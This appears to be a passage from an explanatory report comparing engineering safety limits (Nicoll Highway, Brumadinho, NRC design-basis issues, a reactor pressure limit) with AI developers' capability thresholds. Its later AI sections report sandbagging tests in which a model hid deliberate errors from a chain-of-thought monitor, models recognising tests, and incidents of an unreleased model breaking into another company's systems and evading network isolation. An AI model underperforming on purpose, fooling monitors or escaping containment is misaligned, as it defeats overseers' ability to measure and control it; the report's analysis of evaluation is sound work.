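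Iwasaki also doubts some inclinometer readings. Engineers assumed that the bottom of each measuring tube stayed still. After 1 March, the ground beside the road kept sinking while the nearby wall seemed to stop and even move back, probably because the bottom of the tube was moving.

The alarms on the struts had a different flaw. They guarded only against too much force. As the walls move together, they should squeeze the struts harder. At the seventh level, the walls kept converging, but the force in the strut hardly changed in late March and fell in April. Endicott also found that a strut at the ninth level lost 80% of its required initial force within an hour of installation. The force at that level never exceeded 35% of the design load, and the alarm levels began at 50%, so a strut that had stopped supporting the wall set off no alarm.

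These percentages may not be exact. *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), the Committee of Inquiry's interim report, states that the strut readings supplied by a specialist were wrong. But an unexpectedly low force meant that either the strut or the gauge was not working. Either fault called for an inspection, which an alarm limit for low forces would have prompted.

### The last day

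At about 8 a.m. on 20 April, staff saw walers buckling at the ninth level. The site engineer checked the strut forces and was reassured to find them below the alarm levels. Workers poured concrete into the walers to strengthen them, but the distortion got worse, and they gave up on the ninth level and moved to the eighth. The order to evacuate came in mid-afternoon, and the walls collapsed at about 3.30 p.m.

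The connections failed abruptly because of an earlier repair. After walers buckled at a nearby section in February, the builder had switched from stiffening plates to steel channels. In later laboratory tests, the new connection had about half the required strength and lost most of that strength after first giving way. Ng explains that the open shape of the channels let them sway sideways.

Seven and a half hours was too little time to rebuild the support system but more than enough to evacuate the pit. The site had no trigger for evacuation. Inspectors later visited the authority's other deep excavations and found evacuation plans and drills, but no clear guidelines on when people had to leave at once.

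Saving the structure would have required a decision weeks earlier. The committee called the absence of a stop-work order a critical safety failure. The builder was trying to do two months' work in one to meet a handover date. Ng adds that it hoped to stabilise the pit by finishing quickly and filling it in. This made some sense, because an open pit can still be unsafe after digging stops, and the inquiry listed long delays in installing struts as a contributory cause. But every further metre of digging increased the load on supports already in distress, so the builder needed to stop digging and strengthen them.

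Before the collapse, builders in Singapore could normally install such walls as soon as they had submitted the plans for the temporary works, according to a paper published by ISSMGE, the international society for soil mechanics. Temporary works now need approval first. The Land Transport Authority, rather than the builder, now hires the monitoring contractors, and site staff must immediately report readings above a trigger value to a committee that includes senior staff. Each stage of excavation now has its own movement limit, so a wall is not allowed to reach its total permitted movement in the early stages.

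### Brumadinho: failure without measurable warning

Nicoll Highway gave weeks of warning, but instruments at the tailings dam of the Córrego do Feijão iron mine, near Brumadinho in Brazil, picked up none before the dam failed on 25 January 2019. The mudflow killed 270 people. The slope gave way in less than ten seconds. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) note in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* that a camera recorded the collapse in high quality.

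The panel attributed the failure to *static liquefaction*, which can happen without an earthquake. Loose, wet tailings tend to pack together when they shear. If the water between the grains cannot escape fast enough, its pressure rises, the grains lose their grip on each other and the mass starts to flow. *Brumadinho* (Petley, 2020) describes the failure as starting near the crest and spreading very rapidly through the whole dam.

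Operators had monitored the dam extensively. The Portuguese text of *Brumadinho* (2020) lists survey equipment along the crest, inclinometers inside the dam, ground radar aimed at its face, and piezometers. None of them detected significant movement or change before the failure.

The reason is how the material loses strength. A ductile structure, such as a well-designed steel frame, can deform a long way while still carrying its load, so its movement gives warning. A *brittle* material reaches its greatest strength after very little movement and then weakens abruptly. Its load passes to the neighbouring material, which may fail in the same way. The panel found that the dam was only "marginally stable" and had been creeping, or slowly deforming under a constant load (The Chemical Engineer, *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*). Slow movement was therefore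 normal for the dam. Heavy rain then weakened it further, and the final acceleration was too brief to act on. Even if an instrument had taken a reading every minute and sounded a siren automatically, the slope could have collapsed between two readings.

A structure with brittle parts can still give warning before it fails. The connections at Nicoll Highway were also brittle, but the struts, walls and ground around them deformed for weeks before the collapse. At Brumadinho, brittle material made up most of the dam.

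### Was there really no warning?

According to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019), the panel found no warning that the dam was unstable, but it also blamed "a persistently high water level". Water Power Magazine lists a steep slope and weak tailings near the crest among the panel's contributing factors. Engineers could have assessed these lasting conditions years earlier and might have learned that the dam was weak, even though the instruments showed no change.

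Outside lawyers for Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had hired the panel to find the technical causes, not to establish who knew what. NS Energy reported that the panel's chair, Peter Robertson, said others would address responsibility. Lindsay Newland Bowker, who runs a database of tailings failures, objected that this scope left out what people most needed to know.

In January 2020, prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD, the German company whose Brazilian branch had certified the dam as stable. The prosecutors alleged that the accused had known the dam was unsafe and had concealed it. An analysis in 2018 had put the factor of safety against liquefaction at 1.09, while specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. A dam with a factor of 1.09 fails if it loses about 8% of its strength, compared with about 23% at 1.3.

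Whatever the courts decide about individuals, the minimum factor of safety of 1.3 in the prosecutors' argument is a better limit than movement. The dam would have fallen below it months before the collapse, leaving time to move people or begin strengthening the dam. Those measures would have worked without anyone predicting the trigger. The 2020 tailings standard likewise requires operators to address brittle failure with conservative design criteria that do not depend on the trigger.

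Action levels for movement can protect people only if there is warning before a structure fails and enough time to respond. Where the warning may last only a few seconds, the protection has to be in place already, as a larger margin of strength or an empty area downstream. The dam at Brumadinho had neither, and the mine's offices and canteen were in the path of the mud.

A factor of safety can be miscalculated, as it was at Nicoll Highway. The excessive movement there gave engineers a chance to discover the error. A brittle dam may fail without such a warning, so its strength has to be checked independently before anyone relies on its factor of safety.

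## How do procedures and design drift apart, and who finds out?

A limit that was correct when engineers checked it may later become wrong. Over a plant's life, its owner replaces equipment, rewrites procedures and revises calculations, and any of these changes can make the written instructions inconsistent with the design. On 9 October 1996, the NRC wrote to the operators of every US power reactor to ask how they knew that their instructions still matched the design. The operators had 120 days to answer in writing and under oath.

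The letter, the NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), asked for five things, including the operator's reasons for believing that its operating, maintenance and testing procedures reflected the plant's design bases. Criterion III already required operators to translate the design bases into procedures, but the NRC had relied on volunteers when it earlier tried to have the industry review that work. The other four items covered how the plant controlled design changes, whether its equipment matched the design, how it found and corrected problems, and how well all this worked.

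### What inspectors had found

Design problems became known in 1995 at Millstone, the Connecticut site whose seawater limit appears above, and at other plants. The table gives examples from the letter.

| Plant | Design, analysis or licence | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone Unit 3 | The licence required a steam-driven emergency feedwater pump to be operable | Operating procedures told staff to isolate the pump in certain plant conditions |
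| Millstone Unit 3 | The design basis determined the settings of certain protective relays | The relays had other settings |
| Haddam Neck, Connecticut | The safety analysis report stated the design basis for the station batteries | The calculations of battery size did not agree with it |
| Maine Yankee | The accident analysis assumed that the containment started at 2.0 psig (14 kilopascals above atmospheric pressure) | The licence allowed up to 3.0 psig (21 kilopascals) |
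| Many plants, in a 1996 survey | Refuelling analyses relied on certain assumptions, such as a waiting time before staff move fuel | Procedures enforced some of these assumptions only loosely or not at all |

Maine Yankee shows how a plant can comply with its licence and still be outside its safety analysis. When a coolant pipe breaks, steam adds to the pressure already in the containment. With a starting pressure of 3.0 psig, the calculated peak exceeded the containment's design pressure. An operator who saw 2.8 psig on the gauge would have had no reason to act, because the licence permitted it. The second criterion for an LCO is meant to capture starting conditions like this one, and the plant did have a limit on it, but the limit was too high.

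Revised calculations resolved some of the discrepancies, so those plants had been safe enough but could not prove it. Other discrepancies required physical changes. Millstone's owner altered the protection system of Unit 2 because its redundant channels were not physically separated as the design basis required. At Haddam Neck, the emergency pumps would have had to draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment after an accident. The plant had no detailed analysis to show that the pressure there would be high enough for the pumps to work, and there were doubts about the sump's screen, so it began its refuelling shutdown early.

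The refuelling survey is the clearest case of design assumptions not being translated into procedures. Spent fuel gives off less heat over time, so an analysis may assume that it has cooled for a certain period before anyone moves it. Operators at 12 sites, with 23 reactors in total, had to upgrade their procedures to directly implement the design-basis assumptions.

### How the gaps open

The NRC attached to its letter a draft guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's association. The draft named three sources of discrepancies. A plant's process for changing its licensing documents might be faulty, the plant might have no process for recording changes in the way staff worked, or staff might not know that a feature they were changing was part of the licensing basis. Its examples of changes that could be missed included operators' workarounds and the long-term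 manual operation of equipment meant to run automatically.

Later inspections also showed that some plants had revised calculations without fully checking the effects on other calculations or on operating and test procedures. Some had changed procedures without checking that the assumptions in the calculations still held. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pump must deliver 500 gallons a minute and the test procedure accepts anything above 510. If a new calculation raises the requirement to 540 but nobody updates the procedure, a pump that delivers 520 will still pass its test, and the test records won't show that it falls short of the new requirement.

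The draft guideline therefore proposed sampling in both directions. Reviewers would trace some recent changes to see whether the licensing documents reflected them. They would also pick statements from the safety analysis report and compare them with what operators did, which can reveal gaps that don't appear in any change record.

### Why voluntary programmes fell short

The NRC had known about the problem for roughly a decade. In the mid- to late 1980s, its inspectors found plants making modifications without understanding their design bases. Many owners then began to collect their design documents, and in 1990 an industry group, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, issued guidelines for this work. The guidelines concentrated on gathering existing information rather than redoing missing calculations. NRC staff asked for plants to regenerate missing documents that supported values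 in the technical specifications, and for the council to make the effort a formal industry initiative. The council declined because most of its members were already doing such work or considering it, and it distributed the guidelines for voluntary use.

An NRC survey of six utilities and one reactor supplier, published in 1991, found common weaknesses in their programmes. The organisations had not identified in advance which documents they needed to show that equipment would work, and they did not always check the documents' contents thoroughly. In 1993 the NRC drafted a letter asking plants to describe their programmes, again voluntarily. All but one of the commenters called the letter unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. Meanwhile, after complaints that team inspections were burdensome, the NRC had cut back on those that examined design in depth.

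The NRC was relying on the industry's voluntary programmes while reducing the inspections that could have tested them. According to the draft guideline, an NRC review in 1994 concluded that operators were maintaining their licensing bases adequately. By October 1996 the agency had changed its view, writing that the voluntary efforts had "not been effective in all cases".

NRC staff reviewed the sworn answers in 1997 and concluded that operators had programmes in place and that no further industry-wide action was needed, although the programmes varied greatly in depth and some plants required individual follow-up. Yet plants reported a record number of design problems that same year.

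### What the reports count

That record comes from the NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, published in November 2000 as NUREG-1275, Volume 14. US plants must send the NRC a *licensee event report* when they find, among other things, that they are outside their design basis. The study's reviewers read every report for 1997 and reread those with a design-basis issue. For 1985 to 1997, they used an automated search, whose 1997 results agreed well with the manual ones. They counted a report once for each reactor it applied to.

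On this basis, plants submitted more than 3,100 reports with design-basis issues in 13 years, or about 240 a year. In 1997, 563 of the 1,975 reports of all kinds (29%) had such issues.

The study left out some of the discrepancies that matter most for turning design limits into procedures. It excluded certain wrong setpoint calculations, missed tests, and temporary conditions that arose from operator error or improper procedural requirements, as well as untested components that later turned out to work. Its totals therefore undercount the ways instructions and design disagreed.

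The most frequent contributing causes in 1997 were:

| Cause | Share of the 563 reports |
|---|---|
| Original design error | 70% |
| Deficient procedure | 28% |
| Human error | 23% |
| Poor control of work | 15% |
| Plant modification | 14% |

The shares add up to 150% because plants often cited several causes for one problem. The original design errors dated back to the plant's licensing, so the gap existed from the first day of operation, and "drift" is the wrong word for most of these cases. Modifications, the most obvious way for a plant to move away from its design, contributed to only one report in seven.

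### Why more reports need not mean more errors

A simple relationship governs all such counts:

reported errors = existing errors × share that somebody finds

The yearly number of reports rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997, nearly tripling in two years. Errors made before the plants started up cannot have multiplied in that time, so most of the increase must have come from better searching or fuller reporting. An earlier jump, to 254 reports in 1988, came after the NRC introduced broad inspections of safety systems in 1987.

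Individual plants show the same effect. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, reported 21 issues from 1990 to 1997, and 17 of them came in 1997, many as a direct result of an in-depth NRC design inspection. Between 1990 and 1993, the NRC found 620 design-basis issues in 75 inspections of plants' electrical systems, but the event reports from those years seem to have left out many of them.

The NRC also compared inspection hours with reported issues for 1995–97 and found a correlation of 0.73, so either one accounts statistically for about 54% of the variation in the other. The correlation does not establish which caused which, because inspections uncover problems, but plants with known problems also get inspected more. The analysis left out sites with five or fewer issues, so it cannot show whether a low count meant that a plant was sound or that it had been inspected too little.

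Twenty plants reported no issues in 1997, and 13 of them had received less than the median amount of engineering inspection. This is weak evidence that problems were missed for lack of inspection, since about ten would be expected below the median by chance, and 13 or more would occur about one time in eight. There is stronger evidence of missed problems from four of the 20 plants, where NRC design teams reported potential design-basis issues that were still unresolved when their inspections ended. Many of the 20 also had designs similar to those of plants that did report problems.

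The rating system made matters worse. Several plants with high counts in 1997 had earlier received good ratings for engineering, sometimes after only limited inspection. When a thorough inspection found more problems, the next rating usually fell, which could bring still more oversight. A plant therefore risked looking worse if it searched hard for its own errors.

### Who found them

The 1997 reports also give some idea of who noticed. In 206 of the 563 cases the plant did not specify what had led to the discovery. The other 357 divide as follows:

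| How the issue came to light | Reports | Share of the 357 |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, through an operating problem or routine work | 119 | 33% |
| The plant's own design-basis review | 113 | 32% |
| Follow-up to an NRC notice sent to many plants | 70 | 20% |
| NRC inspectors | 41 | 11% |
| Follow-up to an industry initiative | 14 | 4% |

The NRC attributes 63% of these discoveries to its own attention to design, but that includes all the plants' own reviews, some of which they might have done anyway. Excluding all of those reviews lowers the share to 31%, which still shows that outside pressure mattered. A third of the errors came to light by chance. This is the most worrying figure, because nobody was looking for those errors and some could as easily have stayed hidden.

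Two independent reviews of the same system allow a rough estimate of how many errors remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the errors the first team found. If it has also found half of all the errors, there are 30 in total, and 5 are missing from the combined list of 25. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same easy errors, which is likely when they use the same documents.

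### How much the errors mattered

Most of the errors posed little danger. The NRC ranked 449 of the 563 issues and judged 99 of them (22%) potentially significant for risk. It left out the other 114, which concerned earthquakes and fire, because the methods for assessing those risks were too uncertain. The ranking was a coarse screen that counted an issue as potentially significant if it affected equipment on a standard list and was relevant to the accidents for which that equipment was listed. Issues that required only better paperwork counted as having no risk significance.

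Under a stricter test, the NRC calls an event or condition an *accident sequence precursor* if the probability that it would have led to core damage was at least one in a million. Only three of the 563 design-basis issues in 1997 met this threshold, but design-basis issues were involved in three of that year's five precursors. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show why a regulator could not ignore design-basis issues just because most were harmless.

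The number of issues a plant reported was a poor guide to their severity. Crystal River 3, in Florida, reported 93 from 1990 to 1997, the most of any plant, but none was a precursor. Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, reported 45, including two precursors, and Haddam Neck reported 36, including three.

### The safety limit at 785 psig

Sometimes a new calculation shows that the old analysis was wrong, even though the procedures and equipment haven't changed. Plant staff cannot discover such an error by following procedures or calibrating instruments. General Electric (GE) reported one to the NRC in an analysis it had designed for a safety limit on boiling-water reactors. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports*, a list of defects reported by suppliers and plant owners, dates GE's report to 29 March 2005.

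In a boiling-water reactor, water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. If a fuel assembly produces too much power, a blanket of vapour can form over the cladding, which then overheats. The power at which this could begin is the assembly's critical power, and one of the safety limits sets a minimum for this ratio:

critical power ratio = critical power ÷ actual power

The standard licence text uses 1.07 as an example, so an assembly with a critical power of 5.35 megawatts may produce no more than 5 megawatts. GE's formula for critical power was valid only above 785 psig (5.4 megapascals) and above 10% of normal coolant flow. Below either value, a simpler safety limit held the reactor to 25% of full power. That limit was cautious, since tests at low flow had put the critical power at the equivalent of more than 50% of full power.

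The trouble arose in the analysis of a failed pressure regulator, a device that controls the valves between the reactor and the turbine. If it fails in the open direction, steam rushes out and the pressure in the reactor drops. More steam bubbles form in the core, and the water level rises. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Bases Change to Address GE Part 21 SC05-03* (2006) describes what was supposed to happen next and what the new analysis predicted:

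| Step | Earlier analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Water level | Rises far enough to trip the turbine | Does not rise far enough |
| Signal that shuts down the reactor | Turbine trip | Closure of the main steam valves on low pressure |
| Consequence | Shutdown comes early | Pressure may fall below 785 psig while power is still above 25% |

The reactor would still shut itself down and the breach would last only seconds, but the reactor would exceed a safety limit in an event the plant was designed to withstand. The explanatory text of the standard licence also stated that the low-pressure signal kept the reactor within this limit, but according to the new analysis, the signal could come too late.

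### A dispute about where to write the exception

In July 2006 the industry asked the NRC to let plants change only the *bases*, the explanatory text that accompanies the technical specifications. The new wording would exempt brief drops in pressure from the safety limit, and owners could adopt it without amending their licences.

The argument for this was that as pressure falls, the extra steam bubbles slow down fewer neutrons, so the actual power drops. Water also needs more heat to boil at lower pressure, so the critical power rises. Both changes increase the ratio and move the fuel further from overheating. The Technical Specifications Task Force added that, according to GE, the limit was meant only to stop operators from running at high power and low pressure during start-up, not to cover a reactor that passed through those conditions for a few seconds while shutting down.

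The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaigning group critical of the NRC, quotes the agency's refusal of 27 August 2007. The NRC objected that the change would relax the safety limit itself, so the exception had to be in the technical specifications. It also worried that if the pressure dropped while the reactor was running at high power, the heat already stored in the fuel might damage some of it. The industry's argument about the ratio did not address this heat, which the fuel keeps releasing after its power drops.

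The NRC was right that an owner should not be able to add exceptions to a safety limit in the explanatory text, because the limit would then no longer be a fixed part of the licence. The NRC's technical concern was more tentative, and neither side had a calculation known to be valid below 785 psig with the reactor at high power.

### Twelve years to amend the licences

The eventual solution was to lower the pressure in the safety limit. Of the 28 reactors that had changed it by October 2017, 23 moved to about 685 psig, three to 585 and two to 557. The formula for critical power has to be valid down to the new value, which was a reasonable requirement because the standard licence text already mentioned another fuel supplier's formula that was valid above 580 psig. The dates below come from UCS, and the NRC's list and the industry's request confirm the first two.

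| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2005 | GE reports the problem | |
| 18 July 2006 | The industry asks to change the bases | 16 months |
| 27 August 2007 | The NRC refuses | 13 months |
| April 2012 | The industry gives up and recommends licence amendments | About 55 months |
| 31 December 2012 | The first owner applies, for the two reactors at Susquehanna | About 8 months |
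| 20 October 2014 | The NRC issues the first amendment, for the two reactors at Hatch | 22 months |
| 31 October 2017 | The NRC issues the 28th reactor's amendment, for Nine Mile Point Unit 2 | 36 months |

UCS blames the NRC for tolerating the delay and asked the agency's Inspector General to investigate. The first application came less than eight years after GE's report, not "nearly ten" as UCS says. The NRC's reviews explain only part of the delay. The Susquehanna review took 23 months, but some later ones took only four or five. The longest gap was between the refusal and the industry's change of course, and UCS mentions no NRC deadline for owners to apply.

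UCS also contrasts the delay with the two hours that operators have to correct the critical power ratio when it is out of bounds. This comparison is less fair because the two-hour deadline applies to a reactor already in breach, and it appears to belong to a separate operating limit, an LCO that leaves room for the ratio to fall during a disturbance. GE had not found any reactor in breach of that limit. It had found that a different limit could be breached if a particular device failed.

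Even so, the case for patience depends on the industry's claim that the fuel was safe, which the NRC had declined to accept. If the agency thought damage was possible, it needed to impose an interim restriction or set a deadline for a better analysis. If further work had removed the concern, the NRC could have said so and treated the amendments as routine. An error in the analysis behind a safety limit remained officially unresolved for more than nine years at every affected plant, although a licence gives operators only hours or days to deal with a broken pump.

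When UCS wrote, six of the 34 operating boiling-water reactors had not changed the limit. The two at Brunswick, in North Carolina, did not use GE fuel and may not have had the problem. Cooper, Fermi Unit 2 and Hope Creek used it, and UCS could not establish why their owners had not applied for the change. The sixth was Grand Gulf, in Mississippi.

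## What do AI developers' stated limits require anyone to measure and do?

Engineers base a reactor's limits on calculations of what its fuel and steel can withstand. Nobody can yet calculate how capable an AI model can become before it is dangerous, so AI developers base their limits on descriptions of what a model might do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop.

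Three leading developers set out their thresholds in documents they write and revise themselves. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

### One cyber threshold from each developer

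OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. At the lower one, *High*, a model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model reaches the upper one, *Critical*, if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

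A model crosses Google's threshold when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must then approve a *safety case*, a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before general release.

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them only as a capability to be investigated. The table uses this edition because it tied release directly to thresholds.

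| Item | OpenAI, Critical level | Google DeepMind, cyber level | Anthropic, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Ability to exploit unknown flaws or attack hardened targets unaided (section 2.2) | Help given to attackers (section 2.2.2) | Ability to enhance or automate destructive attacks |
| Permitted value | No number | No number | Absent |
| Check and interval | Before each covered release, and at selected points in development (sections 3.2 and 3.3) | Early-warning tests | For the formal thresholds, after a fourfold rise in effective training compute or six months of improvements |
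| Action | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards (section 2.2) | Security and deployment measures (section 2.1), then a safety case | Consult experts and consider restricting access |
| Deadline | None stated | Before general release | Absent |
| Who may allow the work to go on | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group (section 4.2) | A corporate governance body | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

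OpenAI's threshold specifies the clearest action, which is to halt development, but its permitted value is much less clear. The IAEA asks for wording that leaves no doubt whether a breach has occurred, but two competent testers could disagree about how many systems are "many" and which of them are "hardened". In every column the developer decides whether to continue, whereas the NRC makes that decision after a reactor exceeds a safety limit.

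### How revisions moved the limits

In its 2025 revision of the framework, OpenAI made self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, a separate category. It also removed persuasion because it judged that the risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The revised text lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once attackers can use the rival's model. That may be true, but the clause allows the least careful developer to loosen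 other developers' limits, whereas a reactor owner can't loosen its limits in response to a badly run neighbouring plant.

Anthropic changed its policy more deeply in February 2026. Version 3.0 separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the industry, according to the news summary *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic explained that earlier versions had tried to do both, and that the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary. Any safeguard that became an industry recommendation was weakened, because such recommendations aren't binding. Disclosure became stronger, because the rewrite added public goals that Anthropic grades, and the current version provides for published risk reports with external review.

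Google's changes mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas.

### From test scores to a threshold

OpenAI measures a model's capabilities in two stages. It first runs automated tests. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it does "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by specialists to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence, so no single score decides the outcome.

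OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes biology tests meant to determine whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, Astra might refuse a question it could answer. OpenAI therefore calculated each score a second time with refusals counted as correct.

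| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment raised Astra's result on the third test from well below the threshold to well above it, so Astra passed three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, although the company suspected two of the tests had become too easy to be informative.

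These four thresholds come from the scores of human experts. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI had less evidence. It chose thresholds for three new tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged for each that this was difficult. In one test, the model predicts how changes to a protein affect its function, and the threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. No calculation connects that score with the probability of an epidemic, whereas reactor analysts can calculate what happens to the fuel if protection starts at a given pressure.

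Developers can allow for this uncertainty with a safety margin. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, since the same model may later perform better with improved tools or prompts. It can also apply safeguards before a test requires them. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might reach the High cyber level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a hacking exercise had just risen from 27% for its August model to 76% for its November one. If the threshold had been 60%, an action level set a few points below it would have given no warning before a model passed it. When scores can jump that much, it is safer to assume that the next model will cross the threshold.

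### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test can bias the results, and more testing doesn't average that bias out. Engineers can subtract a known bias from a trip setpoint, but nobody knows how large this bias is.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well. A monitor that read Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. It had caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to detect covert sandbagging reliably.

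The drop of about 16 points is a rough estimate of the possible error. If such a test had a threshold of 80%, a model that scored 70% could still be above it. To rule that out, the developer would need a score under 64%, and would have to assume that the model could not hide more than about 16 points.

Astra sandbagged when instructed to, which shows that it can but not that it is inclined to. Because sandbagging makes a model look weaker than it is, it casts doubt on findings that a model is below a threshold, such as OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below the Critical level in biology and below High in self-improvement, but not on findings that a model has crossed one. OpenAI's framework tells testers to overcome sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, but gives no method for calculating that bound.

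Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

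OpenAI has some contrary evidence. It simulated Astra's responses to 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. In tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. Unstated awareness might, and Astra writes out less of its reasoning than Sol did.

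Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that the environment was fake, the attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack a real target.

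OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but gave no value for that limit.

### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was already tightening its security. In July another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

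OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later. The table compares OpenAI's actions with its framework.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It announced a revision in August, but applied the 2025 threshold in September |
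| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | It held back its largest training run, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August after setting new requirements |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | It encrypted the model's files, isolated its research systems from the internet and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
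| Leadership decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The group made a recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |

Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads the second row. On a strict reading, development should have stopped altogether on 7 August or 1 September, because the framework contained no Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in mid-August. On a looser reading, OpenAI met the condition by specifying safeguards for this one model. The system card describes those safeguards at length, but the public has no earlier standard to compare them with. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody had published the minimum it needed to reach.

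OpenAI acted before it was certain, as the IAEA recommends when operators don't understand a plant's condition. It extended its monitoring on 7 August, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. But both training pauses whose length it gave followed security failures. The second began after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

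### How strong was the evidence?

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, because in one task it failed with the flaw it was given and then succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

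The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software, in which experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

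Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One browser and one operating system are hardly "many hardened real-world critical systems", and Irregular's result could support a lower rating. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but another developer could have applied the same wording to the same results and rated the model High.

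Another Irregular test supports OpenAI's choice more strongly because it involved long, multi-step attacks. Astra completed nine of the ten challenges at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, up 32 percentage points. Irregular ran the test in isolated environments without public internet access. Success at long tasks does not by itself show that the attacks were new or the targets hardened, which the threshold requires.

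### A rule with a deadline

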